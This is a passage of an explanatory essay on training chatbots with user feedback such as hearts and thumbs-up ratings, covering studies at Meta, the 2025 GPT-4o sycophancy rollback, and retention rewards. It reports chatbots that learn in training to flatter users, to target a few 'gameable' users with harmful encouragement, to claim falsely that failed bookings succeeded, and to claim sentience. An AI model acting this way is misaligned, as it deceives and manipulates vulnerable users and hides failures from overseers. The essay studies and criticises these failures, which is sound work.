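The same difference between getting replies and getting approval had appeared on Reddit, where questions tended to draw replies. BlenderBot's replies also contained more questions after reranking, but some of that increase came from the reranking itself, since choosing replies by plain probability raised the share with questions from 32.5% to 43.0%.

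The 20-word signal had the best preference margin but also made replies more unfriendly, which a developer who looked only at the preference result would have missed. Pang and colleagues had expected some trouble, because a long answer from the user can be a tirade.

Han and colleagues studied a signal closer to an upvote. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love Reaction. The researchers chose it over the thumbs-up because it was slightly more strongly associated with users still being active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They then trained a reward model to predict hearts.

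Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. DialogRPT did far worse as a metric, but outside testers had compared its scores with ratings of quality, while this model was tested on the same reaction it had learned from.

The team next trained the chatbot itself. At each step the chatbot wrote four replies to a message, and the team updated it towards the one with the highest score. Repeated updates can make a rare reply common, which Chai could not do by selecting among four candidates. The score gave fixed weights of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, each measured by a separate reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons. The table compares three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Han and colleagues tested them on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

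| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. Meanwhile, replies containing "bye" rose from 7,200 per million to 28,000, or about 74 more for every extra heart. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often close a conversation with a heart. With the highest weight, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to users who had typed gibberish.

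The smaller gain of 9.7% is also less certain than the significance test indicates, because the test treated every prompt as independent even though one user can add many hearts.

The replies also became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training for replies or long messages had the opposite effect on BlenderBot. Rewarding continued conversation discourages polite endings, as DialogRPT's Depth data had suggested, while rewarding hearts encourages them, even in response to a user's first greeting.

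Hearts are a weak predictor of whether people will return. According to Han and colleagues, a user whose share of hearts is ten percentage points higher has 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. Training raised the overall rate of hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. At that ratio, the increase would improve the odds by about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay rather than accompanying a good experience.

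The safety score also fell. Users rarely reward refusals, so the heart model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Han and colleagues say the chatbot maintained helpfulness and safety, which fits the lower-weight version better than the one that produced the headline figure of 28%.

### Learning which users to manipulate

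The critics' most serious concern is that a chatbot can change the person who is judging it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback, partly because deploying a manipulative chatbot to real people would raise ethical problems. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training.

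The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single replies marked good or bad and therefore suits thumbs-up data. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and trained it again. They used four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval for it.
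- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as starting to smoke, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. This is unsurprising in most of the experiments, where every simulated user rewarded them. The more important experiment used the therapy setting and made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else normal advice.

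Reddit votes give a model much less opportunity to learn what works on one gullible reader. Many people vote on the same comment, and a ranker such as DialogRPT has no information about them, so it can learn only what appeals to a crowd. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators: the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply. A chatbot that learns from its own users, however, has their messages in its context, and sometimes a stored memory of earlier chats.

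The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the false claims of success in the booking setting, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less able to recognise. On public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users looked no different from the original.

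How far this applies to real products depends on whether some real users give such feedback. The simulation also described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to tell apart from other users, although the researchers report that the effect persisted without that description. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can learn during training to find a small group of exploitable users, but it only weakly indicates how large such a group is.

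### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

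The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies.

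OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from it. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, given how training on hearts changed Meta AI's tone. The company had more evidence than outsiders do, but it was explaining its own mistake within a week of the withdrawal.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between pairs of replies and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, but the company had trained the model partly on user ratings, so flattering replies could do well in both the training and the test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user data. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about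 behaviour block a release even when such tests look good.

Personal flattery probably has less effect on votes by onlookers, because a reader gains nothing when a comment compliments someone else. But onlookers can favor comments that agree with the crowd.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on user preferences before this update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on ziyunli's personal web page, reported that OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. People involved in the training said that early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. If the report is right, OpenAI had collected the paired comparisons used in RLHF from users on a large scale, and the model became more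 popular but not much more capable.

The harm may have been serious for some people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The count doesn't show how many of these crises a less agreeable model would have prevented, but it shows why a distressed user's thumbs-up is poor evidence that a reply was good for them.

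### Engagement as a development goal at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of engagement training. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase both breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of time periods in which a user engages with the characters, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who do. The two need to be read together because depth can rise when casual users leave.

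After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared eight new versions with their predecessors in week-long randomised tests. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and the team used their choices to train its main reward model. It did not train that model directly on user reactions, which it found noisy even after heavy filtering. It used classifiers that predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

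This is nearly the opposite of what Han and colleagues, also at Meta, had recommended. It also blurs the distinction between engagement signals and deliberate judgements, because the annotators were judging engagement. User behaviour still had a strong influence, because the team adjusted its methods according to which versions succeeded in the randomised tests.

On messages from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Yet breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. That rule catches a chatbot that raises the score without engaging people, but not one that engages people for bad reasons.

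Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8%, in tests where people mildly challenged the chatbot. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general Llama model. Weaker mathematics matters little in a fictional companion but would be a serious drawback in an assistant.

### Return visits as a target

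In August 2025, OpenAI stated in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. But it did watch whether users returned each day, week or month, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

Competition soon made user reactions more attractive again. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo prioritizing improvements to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he asked staff to make "better use of user signals", and interprets this as a push for engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because it is unclear from the quoted words which signals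 he meant or how the company should use them.

The Chai experiment supports OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits, since different labels improved each. But people can return for reasons other than usefulness. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (September 2026) compares ways of training a chatbot to bring users back. Training directly on predicted retention achieved less than half the improvement of a reward that combined many signals from the conversation. A reward for user agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined reward's improvement. A set of 17 signals weighted by their correlation with return visits did worse, which is evidence against the common practice of choosing a signal because it correlates with retention.

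These retention gains are a model's predictions rather than counts of real users who returned, so the 95% might partly reflect that model's own bias towards agreement. If the result holds for real users, a company could end up rewarding sycophancy even without measuring how long users spend chatting.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations in which the chatbot falsely claimed to be sentient also tended to be longer. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, since people already attached to a chatbot may have written more anyway. Either way, a reward model trained on such logs to predict how much conversation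 remained would learn to score romantic messages and claims of sentience highly.

In the September study, training a chatbot only on signs of therapeutic progress, a reward aimed at users' wellbeing, increased users' insight into their problems but also their negative emotions. It left predicted retention almost unchanged, so a company that chose between chatbots by return visits alone would have no reason to pick this one.
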